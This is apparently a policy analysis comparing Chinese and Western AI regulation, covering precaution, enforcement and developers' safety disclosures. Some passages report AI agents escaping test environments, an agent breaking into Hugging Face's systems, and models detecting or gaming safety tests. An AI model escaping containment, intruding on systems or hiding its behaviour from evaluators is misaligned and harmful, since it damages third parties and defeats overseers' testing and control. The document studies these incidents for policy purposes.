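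The last argument is that slowing AI down also hurts defenders, who need powerful models. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company analysed the attack using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The Straits Times reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for this. If China had stopped Z.AI from publishing the weights, Hugging Face would have had one fewer tool for the analysis.

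*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, compares AI with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The paper also mentions dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that Americans accepted more government surveillance. History therefore offers precedents both for and against extraordinary intervention.

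The follow-up also describes "extraordinary" government measures, which tend to act on expected rather than proven harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. California's SB 53 is precautionary, but elected legislators passed it and it lets companies release their models. China's filing system is more drastic in one respect, because officials can hold back a chatbot that has not harmed anyone.

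### The case for acting before the harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and China was among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

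A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel said that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

People who want early action argue that waiting is the worse mistake, mainly because some harms cannot be undone. Every death is irreversible, including those that lead to ordinary safety rules, but a catastrophe leaves fewer people to benefit from the lesson. After an American teenager's suicide, Chinese regulators could still protect other users of AI companions. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic, the evidence would arrive with the deaths that a rule should have prevented. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe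 harms, although it accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire.

But irreversibility alone can't justify a restriction, because people can imagine almost any technology causing an irreversible disaster. There must also be a believable way for it to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled this out. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without changing its path, whereas AI developers keep building more capable systems while researchers are still measuring the old ones.

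Publishing a model's weights is a more practical example of a step that cannot be undone. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can block dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't restrict K3.1 Pro now that its weights are public. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

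Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that restrictions gain little time because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and K3.1 Pro is evidence for this. They conclude that governments should use the time to strengthen hospitals, schools, power grids and other weakly defended systems, but admit that governments have done little to improve resilience. They also accept that tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A sensible policy might delay the publication of a dangerous model until software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. Criminals would still get the ability before long, but the delay could reduce the damage.

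Danger can also arise before a model reaches the public, because developers give untested models tools and computing power to find out what they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment. They argue that a company will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones. That is a reasonable account of how a bank might adopt AI, but it doesn't cover developers' tests. It doesn't cover criminals either, who don't adopt technology in careful stages, as the follow-up acknowledges. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to the original essay, disputes that even ordinary adoption will be slow and predicts a profound jump in capabilities.

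Large, sudden jumps in AI capabilities would be a serious problem for a government that revises its rules after seeing what goes wrong. Google DeepMind's paper offers some reassurance, because it finds that AI does not usually make such jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily. But it also allows that overall progress may speed up. Regulators need to consider how much models change between revisions of the rules, because a model can still cross a dangerous threshold in that time if progress is steady but fast.

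Moonshot's models show how little time regulators can have. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Less than five months later, its successor matched Mythos 5. The tests were different, so the two results do not measure how much Moonshot's models improved. But anyone who concluded in July that Chinese open-weight models would pose little danger for a while had to reconsider by December. Even the CAC's measures on generative AI came after a longer gap than the one between these two results, counting from the release of ChatGPT.

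TC260 updates its Framework once a year. The International AI Safety Report's experts found a yearly schedule too slow even for describing the risks, so they began publishing updates between editions (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

The evidence for acting early can also be unreliable, because models can recognize tests, and the 2026 edition finds that this has become more common. Bad or unclear results are more useful than reassuring ones. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release without waiting for proof that anyone had tried.

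### A small calculation

An example with invented numbers can show why reasonable people disagree about whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution causes society 3 units of loss a year through delayed products, lost research and paperwork. It is worthwhile if it prevents more than 3 units of expected loss a year. Expected loss is the chance of a harm in a given year multiplied by the loss it would cause.

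| Illustrative case | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Is a precaution costing 3 worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 20% | 10 | 2 | No, even if it removes all the risk |
| Disaster, higher estimate | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | Yes, if it removes more than 30% of the risk |
| Disaster, lower estimate | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | No, even if it removes all the risk |

Waiting is cheaper for ordinary harm. For a disaster, the answer depends on which estimate of its yearly chance is right. A precaution that removes all of the risk is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.03%, but one that removes only half of the risk requires a chance above 0.06%.

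Regulators would learn much more from experience about the ordinary harm than about the disaster. The ordinary harm has an 89% chance of happening at least once in ten years, after which regulators can study it. The chance of ten years without the disaster is about 99.0% under the higher estimate and 99.9% under the lower one, so regulators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about which estimate was right. A government that relied only on past harms could underestimate the risk tenfold for decades without noticing.

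The result also depends on how much of the damage people can stop or repair. If strong defences and a quick response limited the loss to 2,000 units, the expected loss under the higher estimate would fall from 10 to 2, and the precaution would no longer be worth its cost. This argument for resilience holds if the defences cost less than the 8 units a year they save and if people can limit the disaster once it has begun, which is more likely for a cyberattack than for a permanent loss of control.

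Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI disasters have no similar record, and there is no precise theory to use instead. People's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to reverse the answer in the table. The figure for the precaution's effect could be wrong in direction as well as size, because restrictions could increase the risk if they weakened defenders or left everyone dependent on a few companies' models.

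These are good reasons not to trust any single number, but a government that chooses to wait is still acting as though the chance of disaster is low, the precaution is ineffective or the precaution is too burdensome, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view turns out to be right.

Cheap precautions pass that test more easily. A reporting rule that cost 0.2 units a year would be worthwhile even under the lower estimate if it removed more than 20% of the risk. Much of the Western law on frontier models imposes duties of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and early warning systems, so their position is much closer to SB 53 than to a ban on open weights. They object mainly to measures that stop people from obtaining or publishing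 models.

Rules can also produce the evidence that regulators lack. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence before acting leads governments to neglect some risks, and notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper proposes 15 goals for rules that would help governments identify and study AI risks, and finds that China, the EU and the United States all have much left to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that well-designed policy can speed up scientific understanding.

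The calculation gives a rough idea of what such evidence could be worth. Suppose a government thinks the two estimates of the disaster are equally likely, and its precaution removes 60% of the risk. If it always takes the precaution, its average yearly cost is 5.2 units: 3 for the precaution and 2.2 for the remaining risk. If it knew which estimate was right, it could take the precaution only when the chance was high. The average would then fall to 4, so perfect information would be worth up to 1.2 units a year. A test that shows whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen can narrow the range of estimates, though no real test can reveal the exact chance of a disaster.

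### Were the incidents of 2026 useful warnings?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). In August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026).

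The July intrusion, which OpenAI acknowledged its agents had carried out, showed that developers can lose control of a model before they sell it to anyone. Two months later, TC260 described similar behaviour in its Framework. Chinese experts can therefore learn from accidents in foreign laboratories as well as from models in real use, though China has not yet written this lesson into its binding rules.

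The intrusion also changed the international debate. In September Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted dangerously and against instructions, and called this "a moment of global awakening" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Seven months earlier, the report's 2026 edition had concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control with no clear way back. The July intrusion does not disprove this, because it was far smaller. However, the edition's evidence stopped in December 2025, so governments that relied on it in July were using a description of older models.

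The August case is harder to interpret because there is a dispute over whether the model's safeguards or the set-up of the test environment was to blame (Ticong, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, 2026). If the set-up was at fault, the incident is weaker evidence that Kimi K3 is dangerous, but it is still a reason to check other test environments. American companies have had similar breaches (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026), so the problem is not particular to China.

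NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) could have left people not worried enough about Kimi K3. Among other things, it measures whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, but a low score on that test does not show that a model will stay inside its test environment. Regulators need to test both attack ability and containment, and a weak model in a badly built test environment may escape more easily than a strong model in a well-built one.

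Both incidents involved computer systems, where learning from small failures works best because intrusions are common, usually leave records, and in most cases do limited damage. If companies report them, minor break-ins by AI agents could give governments time to prepare for a serious one.

There may be no such warning before a biological attack. A terrorist's failed attempt could remain secret, and the first clear evidence that AI had helped could be an outbreak. Kapoor and Narayanan propose controlling the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are worthwhile whether or not the terrorist uses AI, so governments can take them before they know how much AI helps. Models would still need to be tested, because officials need to know which materials and methods a new model makes easier to use.

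A model that deliberately hides its abilities would be harder still to learn from. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if progress were extremely fast and such deception common, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and expect better AI to improve detection as well as deception. They may be right, but incident reports can't settle the question because they include only the cases people notice. If the number of reported escapes falls, regulators will need another way to tell whether models are behaving better or hiding more.

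## Is concern about existential risk a distraction or a competitive tactic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the request a "Cold War playbook". Both sides accept that people could lose control of AI, but they disagree about why a leading American company wants a slowdown and whether it would hurt China.

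### The September dispute

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Two Anthropic researchers had already warned that AI could lead to human extinction.

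Amodei does not want to stop training new models. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The essay targeted distillation too, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen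 America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

The Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and cut-throat competition harm global AI governance, according to Anadolu's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). Guo spoke on 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, which also warns about loss of control.

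State Security Minister Chen Yixin's warning about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber had appeared in the CAC's journal the day before. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen put political security first among six major risks, because hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also warned about espionage, military uses of AI and foreign restrictions on technology, such as an American refusal to sell chips.

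### The suspicion as an argument

The Chinese suspicion is that warnings about existential risk serve mainly to protect the American lead in AI. On this view, if everyone slows down, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and the Americans who want a slowdown are ahead. They also want controls that would hold China back. Talk of extinction also draws attention away from harms that people already suffer and from countries that have little access to AI.

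An example with invented numbers shows when the first step holds. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and each side's progress over the next year is measured in months of work at the normal pace.

| What happens during the year | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Only American developers halve their pace | 6 | 12 | 2 |
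| Both sides halve their pace | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Americans halve their pace, and controls cut China's to a quarter | 6 | 3 | 11 |

A slowdown by itself removes most of the leader's advantage, which explains why Amodei pairs it with export controls. An equal slowdown in both countries preserves the lead, and only a larger slowdown in China widens it. Amodei says he wants to widen the lead, so his Chinese critics are right that his plan requires more of China than of the United States.

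They are also right that the two requests go together. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for advising Washington to slow China's AI instead of promoting dialogue. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

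But the controls do not depend on fear of extinction. Washington began restricting chip exports in 2020 and tightened the rules several times under President Biden. The second Trump administration has largely avoided the word "safety" but has kept restrictions. Trump rejected Amodei's call within two days, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The US government evidently wants to stay ahead of China whether or not it believes the warnings.

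In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), some Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. That may fairly describe what the two camps have in common, but it is useless as a test of Amodei's sincerity because no American position could count as evidence against the claim.

Chinese developers also complain that chip controls make AI less safe. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), several said that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since thorough testing uses a lot of computation. But a laboratory that got more chips could spend them all on training a bigger model, and the same report found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety more as a matter of compliance than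 as a research priority of their own.

Some direct evidence counts against the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments can't show whether attention to catastrophe leaves legislators and regulators with less time and money for immediate harms. Still, California passed laws on both catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in 2025.

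The complaint about unequal access is stronger. Export controls burden people now, though they have done nothing wrong, to reduce a danger that may never arrive. Many governments share this concern about access. Graylin and colleagues report that in submissions to the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. This doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, but it helps explain why a request to slow down from a country that already has the chips persuades so few of the countries that lack them.

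### What a motive can prove

Anthropic has commercial motives. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that Chinese open models threaten the company's business and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that a company's valuation rises once people see its product as deciding the future of civilization. American critics say similar things. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

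A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do, so a commercial motive is a reason to check its claims. Some of Amodei's claims are easier to check than others. Outside investigators have examined the July break-in, and TC260, which has no interest in raising Anthropic's valuation, describes similar behaviour in its Framework. Anthropic's account of how fast AI is improving AI inside its own laboratories depends much more on what the company chooses to reveal. Readers have good reason to discount that account until independent evaluators can confirm it.

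The slowdown would also have drawbacks for Anthropic. Evaluators with an employee's access could report incidents the company would prefer to keep quiet, and slower progress could delay products that bring in revenue. These drawbacks make a purely cynical motive less likely, though a company may accept them if its rivals face them too.

### What Yao, Zeng and Xue have said

Three of China's most prominent voices on AI have expressed grave concern about its risks, even though they have nothing obvious to gain from an American lead. Their claims differ in strength, however.

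Zeng Yi has made the plainest statements about existential risk. In a 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, quoted by MIRI, he said that AI would pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also signed an open letter that year asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models, and a statement that treats preventing extinction from AI as a global priority. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, from bringing "catastrophic risk to humans".

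According to MIRI, Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that large models would start to deceive people once they were intelligent enough, and he urged others to take existential risks seriously. Engineers can test his prediction about deception. Deception alone would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but it would make one harder to notice in advance.

Xue Lan's own words are more cautious. On the same panel as Zeng, he complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which is a point about diplomacy. His clearest statement on the worst outcomes is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article he wrote with Yao and 23 others, published in *Science* in May 2024. The article says that unchecked progress could end in a large-scale loss of life and the marginalization or extinction of humanity. Co-writing it shows that Xue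 and Yao take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

These statements count against the idea that existential risk is an American invention for use against China. Zeng was asking for a pause in 2023, when Amodei, by his own later account, thought the idea made "little sense". The statements don't prove that the danger is real. The three have read much of the same research as their Western colleagues, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

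Someone can also believe both that the danger is serious and that Anthropic is exploiting it. Xiao Qian, who accuses Amodei of protecting his company, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

### The same suspicion about Beijing

Western sceptics likewise suspect that Chinese officials talk about safety for diplomatic effect while their country races ahead. Many of the best-known Chinese statements were indeed made for foreign audiences, and such speeches commit China to very little. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore.

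There is plenty of evidence that China is racing. Chen calls AI the "main arena of global technological competition", in David Cowhig's translation of his article, and recommends that the country treat it as a strategic industry and do more research into chips and software. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China can't leave in American hands alone. Zhou is a businessman whose industry would benefit from such a model, and his remarks are not government policy, but they show how fear of a rival's AI can become a reason to build one's own. Chen does not discuss China's own offensive use of AI, but Martin reports that leaked documents appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

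Racing to develop AI does not prove that a government's concern is insincere, just as Anthropic's sales do not prove that Amodei's is. A government can fear a technology and also fear being the only one without it. A better test of sincerity is what officials tell their own side and what sacrifices they accept.

Beijing does fairly well on the first point, because its concern extends beyond foreign policy. China Daily reports that Chen, writing in a Chinese regulator's journal, called for faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. TC260 sets out its warnings about loss of control in guidance for Chinese companies.

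The sceptics are right that China has sacrificed little for its stated concern about existential risk. No published rule requires Chinese developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and people close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Graylin and colleagues also found comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. Laboratories seldom gave priority to loss of control, although some safety institutes were beginning to. Some Chinese companies have since published fuller safety reports. The sceptics go too far if they conclude that the concern is only for show. The US federal government, which has no binding safety rules for frontier models, would also do badly if judged by what it has sacrificed.

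### What the two countries' documents have in common

One way to look beyond speeches is to compare what each country writes for its own public. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, which researchers fluent in both languages read in the original. The documents include government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models, but not international declarations.

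The researchers read each document line by line and marked every passage that mentioned a particular risk or way of governing AI. They then rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant consistent agreement, "moderate" meant partial agreement with notable differences, and "weak" meant fundamental differences in understanding or emphasis. Two of the researchers rated each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

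They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on the danger that users know too little about how an AI system works. For instance, the American NIST's risk framework and TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI both call for more transparency. They also noted shared concern about reliability and support for involving many groups in governance.

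This is useful evidence that officials in both countries recognize many of the same problems, but it is a limited guide to late 2026. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before TC260 published the first version of its Framework. One of their main American sources was President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. About twice as many documents came from China as from the United States, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people applied the categories. They also excluded state laws, so a similar study today would miss SB 53.

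It is also easier to agree on a risk than on a remedy. The Chinese and American governments both want reliable AI, but a Chinese official, unlike an American one, may consider a politically unwelcome answer a failure of reliability. Shared fears of criminals and terrorists may be a better starting point for talks. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about cyber, biological and chemical misuse to get further in Beijing than proposals about AI escaping human control.

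### What cooperation has produced

China's main achievement is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's speech in the city. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa.

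According to Graylin and colleagues, WAICO could be a rival to the United Nations, designed to spread Chinese standards before the UN agrees on anything binding, or it could complement the UN, whose proposed AI fund would also pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival but that in practice it will complement the UN. Either way, WAICO responds much more to the complaint about unequal access than to catastrophic risk, since training 5,000 people may help their countries use AI well but will not reveal whether a frontier model can evade its developers.

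The two countries with the most powerful models have produced less. Trump and Xi met in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, two months after their governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes both sides' accounts of the meeting. China's official account has one line on AI, which calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, prevent the technology's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders agreed AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

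Bessent's version is the most specific and goes beyond the 2024 Xi-Biden agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese line does not mention military action, and Bessent did not say what would count as "major". If an AI system chose targets for a drone strike and an officer approved each one in two seconds, both governments could say that a human was in control.

Some people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai had a more practical model in mind, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under it, the American and Soviet navies remained adversaries but agreed on signals and rules that made collisions less likely. The equivalent for AI would be a common list of incident types, a standard form for reporting them and agreed thresholds for calling the other side. Neither government announced any such arrangement in Shenzhen.

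## What has each approach achieved so far?

China's rules have led to hundreds of approved services, large labelling campaigns and many penalties. Western rules on frontier models have led to more published information about dangerous capabilities, but few visible penalties. Neither side has had an AI catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that either side's rules work, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet even without them.

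### Speed from problem to rule

China has kept writing rules quickly since the 2023 measures on generative AI. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes an official at the China Internet Network Information Center, who counts around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025.

AI companions allow a direct comparison, because California and China were both reacting partly to the death of a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a Character.ai character. The teenager's mother sued the company in October 2024. California's law on companion chatbots took effect about 14 months later, in January 2026. China's rules are stricter and apply to the whole country, but they did not take effect until July 2026, about 21 months after the lawsuit.

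China's detailed rules for labelling synthetic files have applied since September 2025. The EU's similar duty was due to apply almost a year later, in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems.

The West is well ahead of China on catastrophic risk. The EU's duties on the most powerful models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. TC260 warned in September 2024 that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons, but 27 months later no published Chinese rule appears to require developers to test their models for this risk.

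### Filings and penalties

Companies had filed 439 generative AI services in China by June 2025, and officials put the total above 700 by the end of that year. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* cites an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium, which covers 3,739 generative AI tools in the separate algorithm registry. Filing an algorithm is mostly a formality, so the larger number does not mean that officials have tested thousands of chatbots.

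Neither figure gives a rate of compliance, because nobody has published an estimate of how many services should have filed.

In June 2025 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and penalized more than 3,700 accounts in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules. Penalties announced in February 2026 for breaking the labelling rules covered 13,421 accounts.

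These totals show that regulators are active, but a high number can mean either strict enforcement or widespread violations. Many AI-generated videos still had no label in June 2026. The totals also mix different penalties, from a deleted post to a warning for a large company.

Western regulators have punished ordinary harms too, mostly under laws not specific to AI. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualized fake images made with its chatbot Grok, using the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. A fair count of Western enforcement therefore has to include cases under privacy and platform law, but no single total does.

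### What Chinese developers disclose

The most detailed evidence on disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes the results:

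| Public disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

At launch, 22 of the 31 models had no published result, and a single result is much less than a full safety report. It is therefore too generous to describe the 3.6% figure as the share of models that came with a safety report, as is sometimes done.

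In other ways the figure may make Chinese companies look worse than they are. It gives a small model the same weight as a frontier model, and a company that releases one model in ten sizes can add ten to the total. It also goes back to 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first company safety framework, and it may miss tests that companies ran privately. The study covers no Western companies, so it cannot show how large the gap is between them and Chinese companies.

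Officials know more about model safety than the public does. Companies submit safety assessments when they file, and state-linked institutes run their own tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. CAICT rated the risk of one model controllable, three low and nine medium, which leaves at most two in any higher category. But it anonymized most of its published safety test results, so a hospital choosing between two models would learn that some Chinese models are risky without learning which ones.

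In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), Chinese industry insiders say that their companies manage risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards. This is a reasonable objection to grading companies on whether they publish a long, American-style document. The objection is much weaker when applied to dangerous capabilities, because instructions for making a pathogen are equally dangerous in any country.

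### The change in late 2026

Several Chinese companies began doing more in the autumn of 2026. Most of these measures appear in a December column by Thorbecke.

| Company and model | Measure |
|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | An 81-page system card, which describes a model and its tests, with outside evaluations of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | An outside assessment of whether the model could escape human control |
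| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced cyber capabilities |
| Zhipu, GLM 5.3 | Security reviews, followed by a staged release of the weights |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | New safeguards, with the more powerful version kept closed |

According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The card therefore came after the announcement, but for an open-weight model it matters more whether the card is out by the time the weights are published.

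*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data used to train the model. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because removing the refusals does not give the model knowledge it never had. Someone with enough money and expertise could still train the model in the missing skills.

Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's cyber capabilities, but the model still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks in British government tests. The original version may have been even stronger, or the reduction may have had little effect. Moonshot could settle this by publishing test scores from before and after the change.

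DeepSeek's assessment has a different weakness, because V4 Pro may recognize that it is being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in both V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. It adds that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. If the outside assessors found that V4 Pro did not try to escape control, they would also need to show that it had not recognized the test.

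Zhipu explained its thinking in more detail in November 2026, when it published a voluntary framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set more cautious triggers for testing a model if they plan to publish its weights, because they will not be able to monitor or withdraw it afterwards.

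Developers set that margin by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope. For a model that is good at hacking, for example, a developer might ask whether criminals could afford the computers to run it and whether hospitals could fix the flaws it finds. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models is limited mainly to well-resourced groups, because these models are expensive to run and alter. That limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper, while the published weights remain available.

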